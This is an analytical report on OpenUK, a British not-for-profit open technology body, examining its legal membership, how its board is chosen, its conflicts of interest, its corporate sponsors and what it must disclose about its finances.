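# OpenUK: its members, sponsors, funding and governance

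## What is OpenUK, and who are its members?

OpenUK is a British not-for-profit company that represents the business of open technology, its term for open source software, open hardware, open data, open standards and artificial intelligence. Its work has three "pillars". The community pillar covers awards, a yearly honours list and local meet-ups. The legal and policy pillar covers responses to proposed legislation and contact with politicians. The learning pillar ranges from children's coding camps to training for company founders. OpenUK has held a conference, State of Open Con, since 2023, and it publishes research, some of it commissioned. According to OpenUK's *2024 Annual Report*, the 2024 conference drew more than 800 people, and that year OpenUK set up an AI advisory board and began holding roundtables in Parliament.

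Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition, says in *About the standards question in the OpenUK survey* that everybody must get this permission "without negotiation", so a project doesn't qualify if users must first obtain a patent licence. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also releases data and code. AI openness is OpenUK's wider term for degrees of openness across the parts of an AI system. In its annual report, OpenUK says its broad remit made it possible to be a launch partner in July 2023 for Meta's model Llama 2, which it accepts was not open source. In the same report, it disowns "open-washing", which means calling something open source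 when its licence or contents fall short of the standard.

### Origins

Accounts of when OpenUK began differ. Stuart Mackintosh, who runs the software firm OpusVL, claims on OpenUK's site to have founded it in 2014. Wiki articles give 2016, when an older trade body, the Open Source Consortium, supposedly took the new name. Open Tech Calendar's *Wuthering Bytes* lists the consortium under its old name as a co-host of a conference in 2016, which fits a renaming later that year but does not confirm one. OpenUK was legally incorporated on 16 February 2018, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENUK (11209475)*, its entry in the UK's public register of companies.

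OpenUK began as a club for suppliers. In July 2019 it called itself a "UK membership organisation" for the free and open source supply chain, and it offered members networking, help with business development and a directory where customers could find them. Mica (2019) reported in *OpenUK Events Launch, House of Commons* that OpenUK held a launch in the House of Commons that September, sponsored by the chip designer Arm and by OpusVL. At the end of the year the BCS Open Source Specialist Group, part of Britain's professional body for computing, still introduced OpenUK as "a membership and trade organisation" and invited readers to join.

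Amanda Brock became chief executive of OpenUK in December 2019, and a new board met in London the following month. Companies House lists eight directors who took office on 15 and 16 January 2020. OpenUK now calls this the "founding Board", although the company was nearly two years old and Mackintosh, one of its first two directors, stayed on until December 2021. OpenUK's home page already named hardware and data as well as software in November 2019, although the annual report traces this wider remit to the January meeting.

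The annual report presents OpenUK as a response to Brexit. For years, British open source advocates had focused their policy work on the European Commission, alongside colleagues across Europe. Leaving the EU made that collaboration harder and turned their attention back to the UK government, so the country needed its own body. OpenUK would combine two jobs that were largely separate in the EU, where national associations looked after the industry and OpenForum Europe led much of the policy work. The BCS group gave much the same reason in 2019. But the company existed before anyone made this argument publicly. OpenUK's home page in July 2019 was about suppliers and didn't mention Brexit, so the argument explains the relaunch better than the founding.

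OpenUK largely stopped using the word "member" during the relaunch. By March 2020 it was writing of "participants" and welcoming "participation from non-members". It now says it does "not have Members", which cannot be literally true of a company of its type.

### Legal form

A company limited by guarantee has no shares and so no shareholders. Under the Companies Act 2006, the founders sign a memorandum of association and become the first members on registration (section 112). Others join later under the company's articles of association, which are its internal rules. Each member promises to pay up to a fixed sum towards the company's debts if it is wound up while they are a member or within a year of their leaving (section 11). The sum is usually nominal, such as the £1 in the *Articles of Association* of CCDC, a crystallography data centre in Cambridge.

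In return, the members have the powers that shareholders have in other companies, while the directors run the company. Members can remove a director by a simple majority vote (section 168) and change the articles by a three-quarters majority (section 21). Members who together hold 5% of the votes can require the directors to call a general meeting (section 303).

OpenUK also has an exemption from putting "Limited" at the end of its name. Section 60 of the Act allows this, and for companies that are not charities the conditions are in regulation 3 of the Company, Limited Liability Partnership and Business (Names and Trading Disclosures) Regulations 2015:

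- The company's objects must be to promote or regulate commerce, art, science, education, religion, charity or a profession, plus anything incidental to that.
- Its articles must commit its income to those objects.
- They must forbid dividends and any return of capital to members.
- On winding up, whatever would have gone to the members must go to a body with similar objects or to a charity.

OpenUK's "not-for-profit" label has some legal meaning, because nobody can take a profit out of the company as a member. OpenUK can still run a surplus, pay salaries and lobby for an industry, since promoting commerce is a permitted purpose.

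Charities and community interest companies work under tighter rules than OpenUK. The Charities Act 2011 requires a charity's purposes to be exclusively charitable and for the public benefit, and the Charity Commission supervises it. A community interest company, a form created in 2004 for social enterprises, must show a regulator that its activities benefit the community. It must also accept an "asset lock", which restricts it from transferring assets below market value, even while it is still operating. Among organisations in neighbouring fields, Wikimedia UK is a charity and OpenStreetMap UK is a community interest company. The *Articles of Association of OpenStreetMap United Kingdom C.I.C* contain an asset lock. No specialist regulator checks whether OpenUK's work serves the public, and if OpenUK stopped meeting the conditions of its exemption, the remedy in section 64 of the Companies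 Act is an order to put "Limited" back in its name.

### The guarantors

OpenUK's directors appear to be its legal members, the people who have given the company's guarantee. In its terms for Supporters, the individuals who pay it a small monthly subscription, OpenUK states that a paying "Member" is not a statutory member, and that directors are "included in the Register of Members at Companies House". In December 2021 it described its directors as "accountable to the company as guarantors". Companies House listed nine directors in early 2025. If OpenUK has no other legal members, only the directors have the legal power to dismiss the board.

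That reading is probably right, but it isn't certain. The Supporter terms look unfinished. They begin with the instruction "Add Legal Terms", and they describe twelve-month memberships graded by size of organisation, which do not match the monthly subscriptions that individuals pay. They also give a majority of "Ordinary Members" a say in rejecting applicants, without explaining who those members are. A company normally keeps its own register of members, while Companies House displays a list of directors, so whoever wrote the terms may have confused the two. Neither clue settles whether a director who resigns stops being a guarantor, or whether anyone outside the board is one. Those points depend on the articles and the register of members, which anyone may ask to inspect for a fee under section 116 of the Act.

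### Supporters, Friends and the rest

Everyone else whom people loosely call a member of OpenUK belongs to one of several groups with no standing in company law. Their terms, as OpenUK set them out in 2021 and OpenUK in 2025, compare with the guarantors' like this:

| Group | What it gives | What it gets | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantors | A promise of a small sum on winding up | A member's legal rights | Can remove directors and change the articles |
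| Supporters | At least £3 a month | Event invitations, priority access, a quarterly update, any mentoring scheme | A vote in board elections, according to some of OpenUK's statements |
| Friends | An alliance between organisations with compatible aims | A listing as an ally | None stated |
| Sponsors | Money | Public credit | None stated |
| Volunteers | Unpaid work on committees and advisory boards | A part in policy and research work | None, unless they join the board |
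| Ambassadors | Unpaid advocacy | Recognition | None stated |
| Bodies OpenUK has joined | Places for OpenUK's people on committees and working groups | OpenUK's membership or affiliation | None stated over OpenUK |

It is unclear whether Supporters can vote in board elections. In January 2022 OpenUK promised that anyone who had subscribed for six months in a row could vote for directors and stand for the board. In August 2026 OpenUK still offered Supporters "the ability to vote in our Board elections" on its home page, but the sign-up page, where it suggests a subscription of £5 a month, did not list voting among the benefits.

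Even if this vote worked, it would be weaker than a guarantor's. Supporters could help choose a director, but the Companies Act would give them no power to remove one, and the winner would join the board only if the articles or the existing board allowed it. Other open knowledge bodies give their members more power. Wikimedia UK's members, according to its *Membership*, vote at the annual general meeting that elects the board and passes administrative motions.

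OpenUK's Friends category seems to be falling out of use. Around the start of 2024, the site menu had pages for Friends and "Organisations We Joined". By October 2026 OpenUK had dropped both from the "About" menu, which now lists Partners and Sponsors.

OpenUK is itself a member of other organisations. The best known is Gaia-X, a European project for federated cloud services, whose UK hub OpenUK coordinates. The word "membership" can therefore be confusing. In 2021 OpenUK used the headline "OpenUK Membership" for news that it had joined several international organisations. Ian Burgess, a director since January 2020, describes the company on a personal website as "accountable to its membership" (Burgess, in *OpenUK*), which is hard to reconcile with its having no members.

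### Is it "pay to play"?

OpenUK has long said that it is not a "pay to play" organisation, meaning one in which money buys a role. Its published terms support this as far as participation is concerned. Committees, activities and events are open to anyone who accepts its code of respect and competition policy, whether or not they are a Supporter. Supporters do get one modest perk, priority access to events.

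Under the 2022 rules, only people who had paid for six months could vote, which comes to £18 at the minimum rate. Paying more bought no extra votes. However, employers could pay the subscription for their employees, with no limit on the number, so a company could have enrolled 100 staff for £1,800. A scheme meant to keep companies from buying influence should have prevented this, though there is no sign that any company did it.

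A company apparently cannot buy legal control of OpenUK. OpenUK says its guarantors are its directors, and none of its published categories reserves a board seat for a sponsor. The claim therefore holds up in the sense that matters most for a body with corporate backers.

The drawback of having no voting membership is that OpenUK denies a vote to the community as well as to companies. It could have excluded only companies. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Get involved*, individuals who pay $50 a year can nominate, elect and become directors, while companies "cannot become voting members". Charging for a vote is arguably more "pay to play" than OpenUK's arrangement, but it gives people outside the board more power over who sits on it. Sponsors may also influence OpenUK without a vote, because they help to pay its running costs.

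### OpenHQ

OpenUK also has what it calls a sister organisation, OpenHQ. OpenUK was using the name by August 2025, in *AI Openness and Access for All*, its listing for an event in Mumbai. Lwin (2026), in *AI Openness Report*, dates OpenHQ's "soft launch" to 2025 and says its role is to bring together communities abroad, such as India's, for international policy work. OpenUK announced joint events with OpenHQ at the global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Brock signs the introduction to OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi* (2026) as chief executive of both organisations.

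"Sister organisation" has no fixed meaning in company law. It could mean a subsidiary, a separate company under the same people, or a second name for the same company. Lwin's release gives a company number for OpenUK but not for OpenHQ, and OpenUK's announcements don't give OpenHQ's owner or country of registration. If OpenHQ is a separate company, it has its own legal members and accounts, and sponsors' payments to it need not appear in OpenUK's accounts.

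## Who runs OpenUK, and how are they chosen?

A board of directors runs OpenUK and oversees its chief executive. The directors are apparently also its only guarantors, so how OpenUK chooses them matters more than it would in a body with a large voting membership.

### The board's work

OpenUK's *Non-Executive Director Role Description* (2025), written for that year's recruitment round, describes the role of directors who are not managers. They are unpaid and serve an initial three-year term, with one more possible if the board is satisfied with their work. They attend up to ten two-hour board meetings a year, at most two of them in person. They also sit on a committee and attend events such as State of Open Con and the annual awards. Every director must have been tax resident in the UK for the previous 12 months, which excludes sponsors' overseas executives but not their British staff.

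The board has the same formal powers as any company board. Directors help set strategy, check that managers meet agreed goals, and make sure financial controls and risk management are sound. They also oversee the appointment and removal of senior executives. The board meets for twenty hours a year, which is not much time for this work, so it must rely heavily on its committees and on what the chief executive brings to it.

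Directors must also help in "identifying and securing sources of funding". This duty is common on non-profit boards, but it can conflict with the "independent oversight" expected of directors in the same document. A director who works for a large technology company is well placed to secure its funding, and would then have to judge OpenUK's dealings with it.

### The chief executive

Amanda Brock is both chief executive and a director. According to Companies House, Brock became a director on 22 February 2019, nine months before becoming chief executive, and everyone else now on the board joined later. Brock also appears to have a vote, since *Giving Thanks for our New Board Members* (Lwin, 2025) lists Brock among the directors and mentions only two non-voting attendees, the company secretary and the general counsel.

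Chief executives of ordinary companies often sit on the board, while those of British charities usually attend meetings without being trustees. Brock is both OpenUK's chief executive and a director, and so takes part in decisions by the board that supervises Brock's work. The other directors, of whom there were 15 in late 2025, could easily outvote Brock. They could also end Brock's employment, but removing Brock as a director would normally take a vote of the guarantors.

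In its July 2026 report on AI openness, OpenUK listed these outside roles for Brock:

- advisory posts with the Cabinet Office's Open Standards Board and with UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, on digital research infrastructure and exascale supercomputing
- the "commercial boards" of four companies: Mimoto, Scarf, FerretDB and Space Aye
- an advisory post with KDE, a free software community
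- fellowships of the Open Forum Academy and the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language
- European representative of OIN, the Open Invention Network, which pools patents to protect Linux and related software
- ambassador for the Open Charge Alliance, which promotes open standards for charging electric vehicles.

The commercial boards appear under the heading "Advisory Appointments", so they may not be legal directorships. OpenUK doesn't say which of the roles are paid.

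This list may also be out of date. The profile in OECD's *Amanda Brock* lists awards from 2025, while the biography in the 2026 report stops at 2024. The OECD profile adds an honorary professorship at Bristol, a place in an expert network of the International Telecommunication Union, and a board seat at the Mojaloop Foundation, which develops open source payment software. The profile leaves out the Cabinet Office and exascale posts.

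Brock holds an honorary position at the Rust Foundation, which is led by one of the directors who oversee Brock at OpenUK. Rebecca Rumbul was the foundation's chief executive when she joined OpenUK's board in 2023. The connection is fairly mild, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small.

### Was there ever an election?

In OpenUK's newsletter *4th May 2021* (2021), Brock announced that the first board elections would take place in the first week of November, with six seats available. The rules that OpenUK still had online in January 2022 provided for 12 directors with two-year terms, with half the seats up for election each year. Supporters would vote anonymously online by single transferable vote, ranking the candidates. Matt Jarvis, a founding director, helped draw up the supporter model, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Matt Jarvis*.

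The election probably never happened. OpenUK's newsletter *26 November 2021* (Brock, 2021), sent about three weeks after the planned vote, covered the month's awards, sustainability event and children's courses but didn't mention a ballot. Companies House shows no new director between March 2020 and February 2022. Two directors resigned on 7 December 2021, and three joined on 22 February 2022. In *1 March 2022*, Cheung (2022) announced the three new directors and thanked the two who had left, again without mentioning an election. Later directors joined one or two at a time, in July 2022 and in March, April and June 2023, which doesn't look like the result of an annual ballot.

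This evidence does not quite rule out an election, because Companies House would have had no new appointments to record if Supporters had re-elected six sitting directors in November 2021. But an organisation would normally publish the result of its first election, and there is no sign that OpenUK did.

OpenUK was still advertising Supporters' right to vote in August 2026, though inconsistently, and does not seem to have announced an end to it. Burgess, one of the directors, calls the board "elected" without saying by whom. However, OpenUK chose its newest directors by another method, in which Supporters had no stated role.

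### The 2025 recruitment round

OpenUK invited applications for its board in autumn 2025, with a deadline of 14 October. Two sitting directors, Rumbul and Terence Eden, led the process. They received 73 valid applications, and eight people joined the board. According to Lwin, the selection used a "skills matrix", a chart of the skills the board needed and those it lacked, which included finance and marketing. Lwin also describes the eight as the first directors chosen through open applications, which is further evidence that earlier boards filled vacancies more privately.

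A reasonable argument for this method is that a small electorate of paying Supporters might choose eight well-known programmers and nobody who understands accounts. The process was also more open than the 2021 plan in one respect, because any UK resident could apply without having paid a subscription.

But the board now chooses its own successors. OpenUK has not published the scores or the shortlist, or said who made the final decision, and nobody outside the board seems to have had a veto. At least two of the eight already had links with OpenUK. Justin Cormack belonged to its Founders Forum in 2021, and OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) is about Mathew Lodge's company. Lwin expects the next round in two or three years, so the same directors could stay until at least late 2027.

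It is unclear how the new term limit applies to longer-serving directors. Burgess, Eden and Dawn Foster joined in January 2020, so two three-year terms would have ended in January 2026. OpenUK may have restarted the count of their terms, or the limit may apply only to new directors.

### Who is on the board?

OpenUK named 16 directors in November 2025. The announcement did not list their employers, so the table takes them from older OpenUK pages and from Digitalisation World's article on the 2023 appointments, *OpenUK strengthens world leading Board with six new appointments*. Some directors may have changed jobs since.

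| Director | Joined | Employer or role | Date of that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Brock | 2019 | Chief executive, OpenUK | 2026 |
| Ian Burgess | 2020 | Not stated | – |
| Terence Eden | 2020 | Our Future Health UK | 2023–24 |
| Dawn Foster | 2020 | CHAOSS, which studies the health of open source projects | 2023–24 |
| Lorna Mitchell | 2022 | Redocly | 2023 |
| Rebecca Rumbul | 2023 | Rust Foundation | 2023 |
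| Martin Woodward (chair) | 2023 | GitHub | 2023 |
| Hiren Parekh | 2023 | WIT Consulting | 2023 |
| Mathew Lodge | 2025 | Diffblue | 2024 |
| Ashley Ward | 2025 | Not stated | – |
| Alex Chircop, Justin Cormack, Margherita Di Cerbo, Maria Lema, Mike McQuaid and Clare Schramm | 2025 | Not stated | – |

In OpenUK's *Ashley Ward*, Ward's profile, OpenUK describes work on helping organisations use open source software containers securely, but doesn't name the employer.

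Christopher James Weston has since joined the board, on 30 April 2026, according to CorpSignals, a website that republishes company filings. About three weeks later, the site put the number of directors at 16. There were already 16 before Weston joined, so one of them had probably left. OpenUK's board page from December 2025 doesn't show who left, because it already omitted Burgess, Foster, Lema and Ward. The page was probably incomplete, since Ward had become a director only days earlier. It is unclear whether the board changed again before December 2026.

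Only one of the 16 directors, Woodward, is known to work for a general sponsor, an organisation that helps to pay OpenUK's running costs. He is a vice president at GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, another general sponsor. The true number could be higher because the employers of eight directors are missing, but sponsors' staff would be a majority only if all eight worked for general sponsors.

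Andrew Wafaa, who ran the open source office at Arm, joined the board in April 2023 and chaired it until he left in September 2024. He was therefore a director when OpenUK became a launch partner for Llama 2. Woodward, from GitHub, followed him as chair and wrote the letter inviting people to apply for the board (Woodward, 2025). Arm and GitHub are both general sponsors, so OpenUK has had two chairs in a row from companies that fund it. In May 2024 the two men held two of the 12 registered directorships, a larger share than Woodward's one place in 16. A chair normally has only one vote, or a second in a tie, but also runs the meetings and usually deals most closely with the chief executive.

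### Conflicts of interest

Directors owe their duties to OpenUK, whoever employs them. The Companies Act 2006 has several rules that matter here:

- Directors must promote the company's purposes (section 172) and exercise independent judgement (section 173). They can't simply follow an employer's instructions.
- They must avoid situations in which their interests or other duties conflict, or might conflict, with the company's interests (section 175). The other directors can authorise such a conflict if the articles don't prevent it, but the conflicted director's vote doesn't count.
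- They must not accept benefits from outsiders for being a director or for acting in a particular way as one (section 176), unless the benefit could not reasonably create a conflict.
- If they have a direct or indirect interest in a proposed deal with the company, they must declare its nature and extent to the other directors (section 177).

If GitHub were renewing its sponsorship, Woodward's job could amount to an indirect interest in the agreement, and section 177 would then apply. Woodward would not have to declare anything the other directors already knew, such as the job itself. The standard articles for guarantee companies stop an interested director from voting on the deal, but the Act doesn't automatically do so, and a company can adopt different articles.

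Sponsors' influence over policy positions is harder to police. If OpenUK campaigned for a rule that would help GitHub, there would be no deal between the two, so the question would fall under section 175, which covers conflicts between a director's interests and the company's. A director could reasonably say that GitHub and OpenUK want the same thing, which may often be true, and shared views don't create such a conflict.

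By law, directors declare their interests to one another, but the public has no general right to see the declarations. OpenUK does not appear to publish a conflicts policy or a register of directors' interests. In its role description, OpenUK asks for "integrity, inclusivity and neutrality" but does not tell applicants to declare an employer's sponsorship.

Published minutes would help, and in November 2025 Lwin promised that OpenUK would put abbreviated board minutes on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and give an update after a strategy day on 14 January. It is unclear whether any minutes have appeared. OpenUK's newsletter a few weeks after the planned strategy day did not cover the board meeting (OpenUK, 2026). Under section 248 of the Act, companies must keep minutes of directors' meetings for ten years, but they don't have to publish them.

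### Advisers, officers and ambassadors

Many other people have OpenUK titles but no vote on its board. OpenUK's *Leadership Team* listed 24 people in December 2025, including a chief technology officer, a chief sustainability officer and a "chief future founder". The company has about three employees, so most of the 24 must be volunteers or outside advisers. One is Sonia Cooper, a lawyer at Microsoft.

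Jim Davies has been company secretary since February 2022 and works unpaid. He and the general counsel advise at board meetings. The November announcement named Chris Eastwood as the new general counsel, but the leadership page listed Chris Eastham as chief legal officer and Rochelle Farmer as general counsel, so "Eastwood" may be an error for "Eastham".

Advisory boards give OpenUK specialist knowledge. Lwin (2024), in *OpenUK May 2024 Newsletter 2*, introduced the AI Advisory Board and promised 11 more, on subjects such as security, space and quantum computing. The AI board would guide OpenUK on policy, produce its own work, and write its terms of reference at its first meeting. King's College London's *King's scientist joins prestigious AI Advisory Group* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Elena Simperl was nominated to the board.

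The AI board initially had 15 members, according to OpenUK's *AI Advisory Board*. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, chaired it, and Brock was a member. Two others worked for current general sponsors, Matthew Crawford at Arm and Cooper at Microsoft. Ben Brooks came from Stability AI, a developer of open-weight image models. By May 2026 OpenUK listed 11 members and no chair. Lawrence, Brock and Cooper had left, and Robbie Jerrom of Red Hat, another general sponsor, had joined. Sponsors' staff still held two places, a larger share than they are known to have on the main board.

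The AI board can apparently decide what to study and what to recommend. It has no evident power to commit OpenUK to a position, spend its money or appoint a director, though the directors may have delegated such a power privately. The original web page had headings for terms of reference, a road map and outputs but nothing under them, so it is hard to tell how much the advisers have shaped OpenUK's policy.

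Ambassadors promote OpenUK's work, and apprentice ambassadors are a junior grade. Like directors, they must have been UK tax residents for the previous 12 months. OpenHQ, the sister organisation, recruits its own ambassadors from outside the UK. OpenUK gives neither group a stated role in choosing directors or deciding policy.

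## Who pays for OpenUK, and what must it disclose?

OpenUK relies largely on sponsorship, and nearly all the backers it names are companies. It describes its income as sponsorship, grants and donations from "enterprises, philanthropic organisations and the public sector". It thanks many backers publicly but doesn't say how much any of them pays, and the law doesn't require it to.

### Funding streams

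General sponsors contribute to OpenUK's running costs every year. They have two ranks, "lead general" and "general", though OpenUK's reports list them together. Project sponsors pay for one activity, such as a conference, a report or an award. Losing a general sponsor is more serious than losing a project sponsor, because it affects the running of the whole organisation and not just the size of one activity.

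Grants and donations are harder to trace. In *We Didnt Start the Fire…Open Source Software in 2025*, an October 2025 slide deck, Brock mentions support and mentoring in 2023 for six energy projects "given £1.8m". The money apparently went to the projects, so it shouldn't be counted as OpenUK's income. Brock doesn't say whether OpenUK was paid for the mentoring.

OpenUK also does research for clients. The same slides mention a report that the NHS commissioned in 2022, the only commission they name. OpenUK offers experts for consultancy too, and its Companies House entry lists IT consultancy, market research and online retail among its lines of business.

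Supporters' subscriptions probably make up a small part of OpenUK's funding. OpenUK's home page lists Supporters first among its funders, but OpenUK doesn't publish how many there are. Its meet-up group had about 1,500 members at the end of 2024. If all of them had paid the minimum £3 a month, OpenUK would have received about £54,000 a year, but the real figure is probably far lower.

Conference tickets also bring in some money. In 2024, 800 tickets at the full price of £199 would have raised about £159,000, but OpenUK gave some tickets away and had more than 200 speakers. OpenUK said its sponsors made both the price and the free tickets possible, which suggests that ticket sales did not cover the cost of the event.

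OpenUK also receives help in kind, including meeting rooms, event space, web support and volunteers to staff the conference. The law firm Fieldfisher was an in-kind sponsor of OpenUK's 2023 report on AI, and one of its partners, Chris Eastham, has been OpenUK's chief legal officer. Runa Capital, GitHub and Scarf contributed data for the 2024 research.

### The general sponsors

In its July 2026 report on AI openness, OpenUK thanked six general sponsors: Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat. Several are connected, and most have also paid for particular projects.

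| General sponsor | Ownership or ties | Other support for OpenUK |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | SoftBank holds most of its shares | 2023 and 2024 conferences, a photo exhibition, a 2024 award |
| GitHub | Microsoft owns it | 2023 AI report, 2024 conference, research data |
| Google | Part of Alphabet | 2023 and 2024 conferences |
| Linaro | Arm was a co-founder | A 2024 award |
| Microsoft | Listed company | A track at the 2024 conference |
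| Red Hat | IBM owns it | Venue for a 2024 party |

The six names represent five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub. IBM isn't listed separately, but it owns Red Hat, so another of the largest American technology companies indirectly backs OpenUK.

It is less clear whether Linaro should be counted with Arm. Arm and several other chip companies set it up in 2010 to develop open source software for Arm-based processors. Its work still helps make Arm's designs more useful, so the two have similar commercial interests. That doesn't make Linaro an Arm subsidiary, and it has had other corporate members. Counting the two together leaves four groups: Microsoft, Google, IBM and Arm.

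The list has changed little in recent years. OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024), published that December, named the same six sponsors and SUSE, a European Linux company. By July 2026, SUSE was no longer on the list and no new general sponsor had replaced it. OpenUK has not explained why.

These names come from OpenUK, but at least one sponsor, Google, confirms the relationship. Its *Organizations we support* list includes OpenUK among about 30 open source bodies, without giving an amount. The payment is probably trivial for Google, but OpenUK is so small that losing one general sponsor could lead to someone losing their job.

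### Conference, award and report sponsors

The conference has had a wider group of sponsors. IEEE, an international engineering and technical standards body, was the headline sponsor in 2023, according to OpenUK's *State of Open Con 23*. Brock's post before the event, *What's happening at SOOCon23?*, listed Arm and the law firm Bristows in the next tier, "Incredible", and Google and the consultancy Avanade below them as "Fantastic". Other non-profits could have free exhibition tables.

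For 2024, OpenUK named eight main sponsors: Arm, Avanade, Cisco, GitHub, Google, the Open Data Institute, the Digital Catapult and Stability AI. Eight more sponsored tracks, including Microsoft, SUSE, the database companies Percona and FerretDB, and the Open Invention Network. Brock has roles at FerretDB and the Open Invention Network, though OpenUK doesn't say when either role began.

The 2025 sponsors are harder to establish. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, was one of them. Its logo was in the conference's sponsor list, where a user of Ubuntu's forum (2025) pointed out that the logo's link was broken. Ubuntu's *Event Report* (2025) describes the speakers' and sponsors' reception, which Canonical also hosted at its London office. Brock was Canonical's general counsel for five years.

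OpenUK says sponsorship doesn't buy a speaking slot. "Nobody pays to speak", Brock said in *OpenUK's State of Open Con returns in 2025* (Lwin, 2024), and anyone could submit a talk. But some of the people who chose the talks worked for companies that had sponsored tracks the year before. Percona's chief executive co-chaired the finance track, someone from the security firm ControlPlane co-chaired the software track, and Sonia Cooper of Microsoft hosted the open data track. Brock alone chaired the AI openness track. All three company representatives may well have been chosen for their expertise.

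Each category of OpenUK's awards has its own sponsor. The 12 sponsors in 2024 included Linaro for software, Arm for "belonging" and AutoGPT for AI. The field is small, so roles can overlap. Iain Mitchell, a senior lawyer who is OpenUK's honorary KC, sponsored the law and policy award, which Eastham won. Stability AI won the AI award nine months after sponsoring the conference. Neither result shows that money or friendship swayed the judges, but both would be easier to defend if OpenUK published how it judges the awards.

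GitHub and the cloud company Civo sponsored OpenUK's 2023 report on AI openness, *State of Open*. OpenUK stated in the report that donors and sponsors neither approve nor disapprove its content. This assurance is useful, but it doesn't cover who suggests the subject.

### Has Meta paid OpenUK?

There is no public record that Meta has ever paid OpenUK. Meta was not among the general sponsors in December 2024 or July 2026, or among the named sponsors of the 2023 and 2024 conferences, the 2023 AI report or the 2024 awards.

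OpenUK was a launch partner for Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, which raises the question of whether Meta paid it. OpenUK has written about the partnership at least twice, in its 2024 annual report and in July 2026. Both times it said that its board had agreed unanimously, and it mentioned no fee, grant or sponsorship from Meta. Meta may have paid nothing, since launch partners often lend their names to a product without being paid.

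That doesn't prove Meta gave OpenUK no money, because OpenUK would not have had to disclose a donation, a research commission or a minor conference sponsorship. OpenUK could settle the matter by saying whether Meta has ever given it money or help in kind.

### Assets, debts and staff

OpenUK's financial year ends in February. It had filed its accounts to February 2025 by the end of 2025. Its accounts to February 2026 were due by 30 November 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenUK met that deadline.

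The authoritative record is the filings at Companies House. The figures below come from CorpSignals, a company-data site that rounds some of them and warns that they may be inaccurate. The site also mixes two periods, showing its headline figures beside an older written summary that describes a company with ten directors and different finances. The years in the table are inferred from these details, and the first column is calculated from the percentage changes in the summary.

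| | February 2023 (implied) | February 2024 (probable) | February 2025 (probable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assets | About £140,000 | £102,601 | £249,339 |
| Cash | About £36,000 | About £16,000 | Not given |
| Net assets | About £11,000 | About −£11,000 | Not given |
| Employees | Not given | 4 | 3 |

If these figures are roughly right, OpenUK was in a weak position in early 2024. Its debts exceeded its assets by about £11,000, so it owed at least £114,000 in total. Its bank borrowing and the amount customers owed it had both grown. A company in this position can lawfully carry on if it can pay its bills as they fall due, but £16,000 would not pay four people for long.

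Current assets had more than doubled a year later, but this may not mean that OpenUK's finances had recovered. Current assets include unpaid invoices as well as cash. When a sponsor pays in advance, a company's cash and liabilities rise by the same amount, because the company still owes the sponsor the event. Without a figure for OpenUK's debts in 2025, the £249,000 is weak evidence that it was better off.

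The balance sheet's date makes it harder still to interpret. From 2023 to 2025, OpenUK held its London conference in early February each year, only weeks before its year-end. Some sponsors may not have paid by year-end, and OpenUK may still have owed money to suppliers, so the totals could be quite different in summer.

A balance sheet also doesn't show a company's income, because it lists only what the company owns and owes on one day. If a sponsor gave OpenUK £50,000 in April and OpenUK had spent it all on salaries by January, the February balance sheet would not show the money. Income appears in the profit and loss account, normally as a total with no breakdown by sponsor.

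OpenUK is registered for VAT, which is weak evidence of its income. Registration is compulsory for a business with taxable sales above £90,000 a year (£85,000 before April 2024), but smaller businesses can register voluntarily. OpenUK's income is probably above that level, which would be consistent with its paying several staff and running a conference for 800 people.

### The 2026 conference

OpenUK's dependence on sponsors is clearest in what happened to State of Open Con in 2026. In mid-October 2025, Brock was still advertising a London conference for 3 and 4 February, with up to 1,000 delegates, more than 200 speakers and at least 50 partners. OpenUK cancelled it on 2 December. *State of Open Con 2026* (Lwin, 2025) announced five smaller events instead, provisionally in Bristol, Belfast, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Cardiff, most of them probably with a single track of talks.

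Lwin blamed a shortage of money and resources across open technology, which was affecting "sponsorship availability" and people's ability to travel. The announcement also presented the change as a way to reach audiences outside London. That may be sincere, but an organisation would not usually drop its main conference two months beforehand just to hold regional events. Eight new directors had also just joined the board and may have wanted a change, though Lwin didn't mention this.

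The existing sponsors all agreed to the new format, so OpenUK had secured some support, though presumably not enough for London. All six general sponsors also stayed and were still listed the following July. The shortfall seems to have affected project funding more than funding for basic running costs. In practice, sponsors as a group can decide whether OpenUK's largest event takes place, even if none of them has a vote or any say over the programme.

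OpenUK plans to bring its conference back to London on 9 and 10 February 2027, and in July 2026 it was again expecting 1,000 people. The accounts for the year to February 2026 are the first since the conference began that cover a year without one in London. Comparing that year's income with the previous year's would give some idea of how much the event brings in, but OpenUK can probably keep its income private.

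### What the law makes public

The Companies Act lets small companies publish very little. For OpenUK's year to February 2026, a company was generally small if it met two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £10.2 million, total assets of no more than £5.1 million, and no more than 50 employees. OpenUK easily meets the last two. Under section 444 it must file a balance sheet, but it can leave out its profit and loss account and directors' report. It must also disclose its average number of employees.

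Small companies can usually skip an audit too. Members can require one under section 476, but in a company without shares, at least a tenth of the members must request it. If OpenUK's 16 or so directors are its only members, any two of them could require an audit, but Supporters and sponsors could not.

Parliament voted in 2023 to make small companies file a profit and loss account, but the government did not plan to bring this in before April 2027. Even then, OpenUK would have to disclose only its total turnover, not its sponsors' names. If it were a registered charity, its annual income and spending would already be on the Charity Commission's public register.

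The UK's lobbying register reveals even less about a body like OpenUK. Under the Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014, it covers only consultant lobbyists, meaning VAT-registered businesses that contact ministers or permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) on behalf of a paying client. OpenUK is VAT-registered, but it normally speaks on its own behalf. The Act also exempts many representative bodies whose income comes mainly from the people they represent and for which such contact is incidental. The register doesn't cover contact with backbench MPs, advisers or junior officials.

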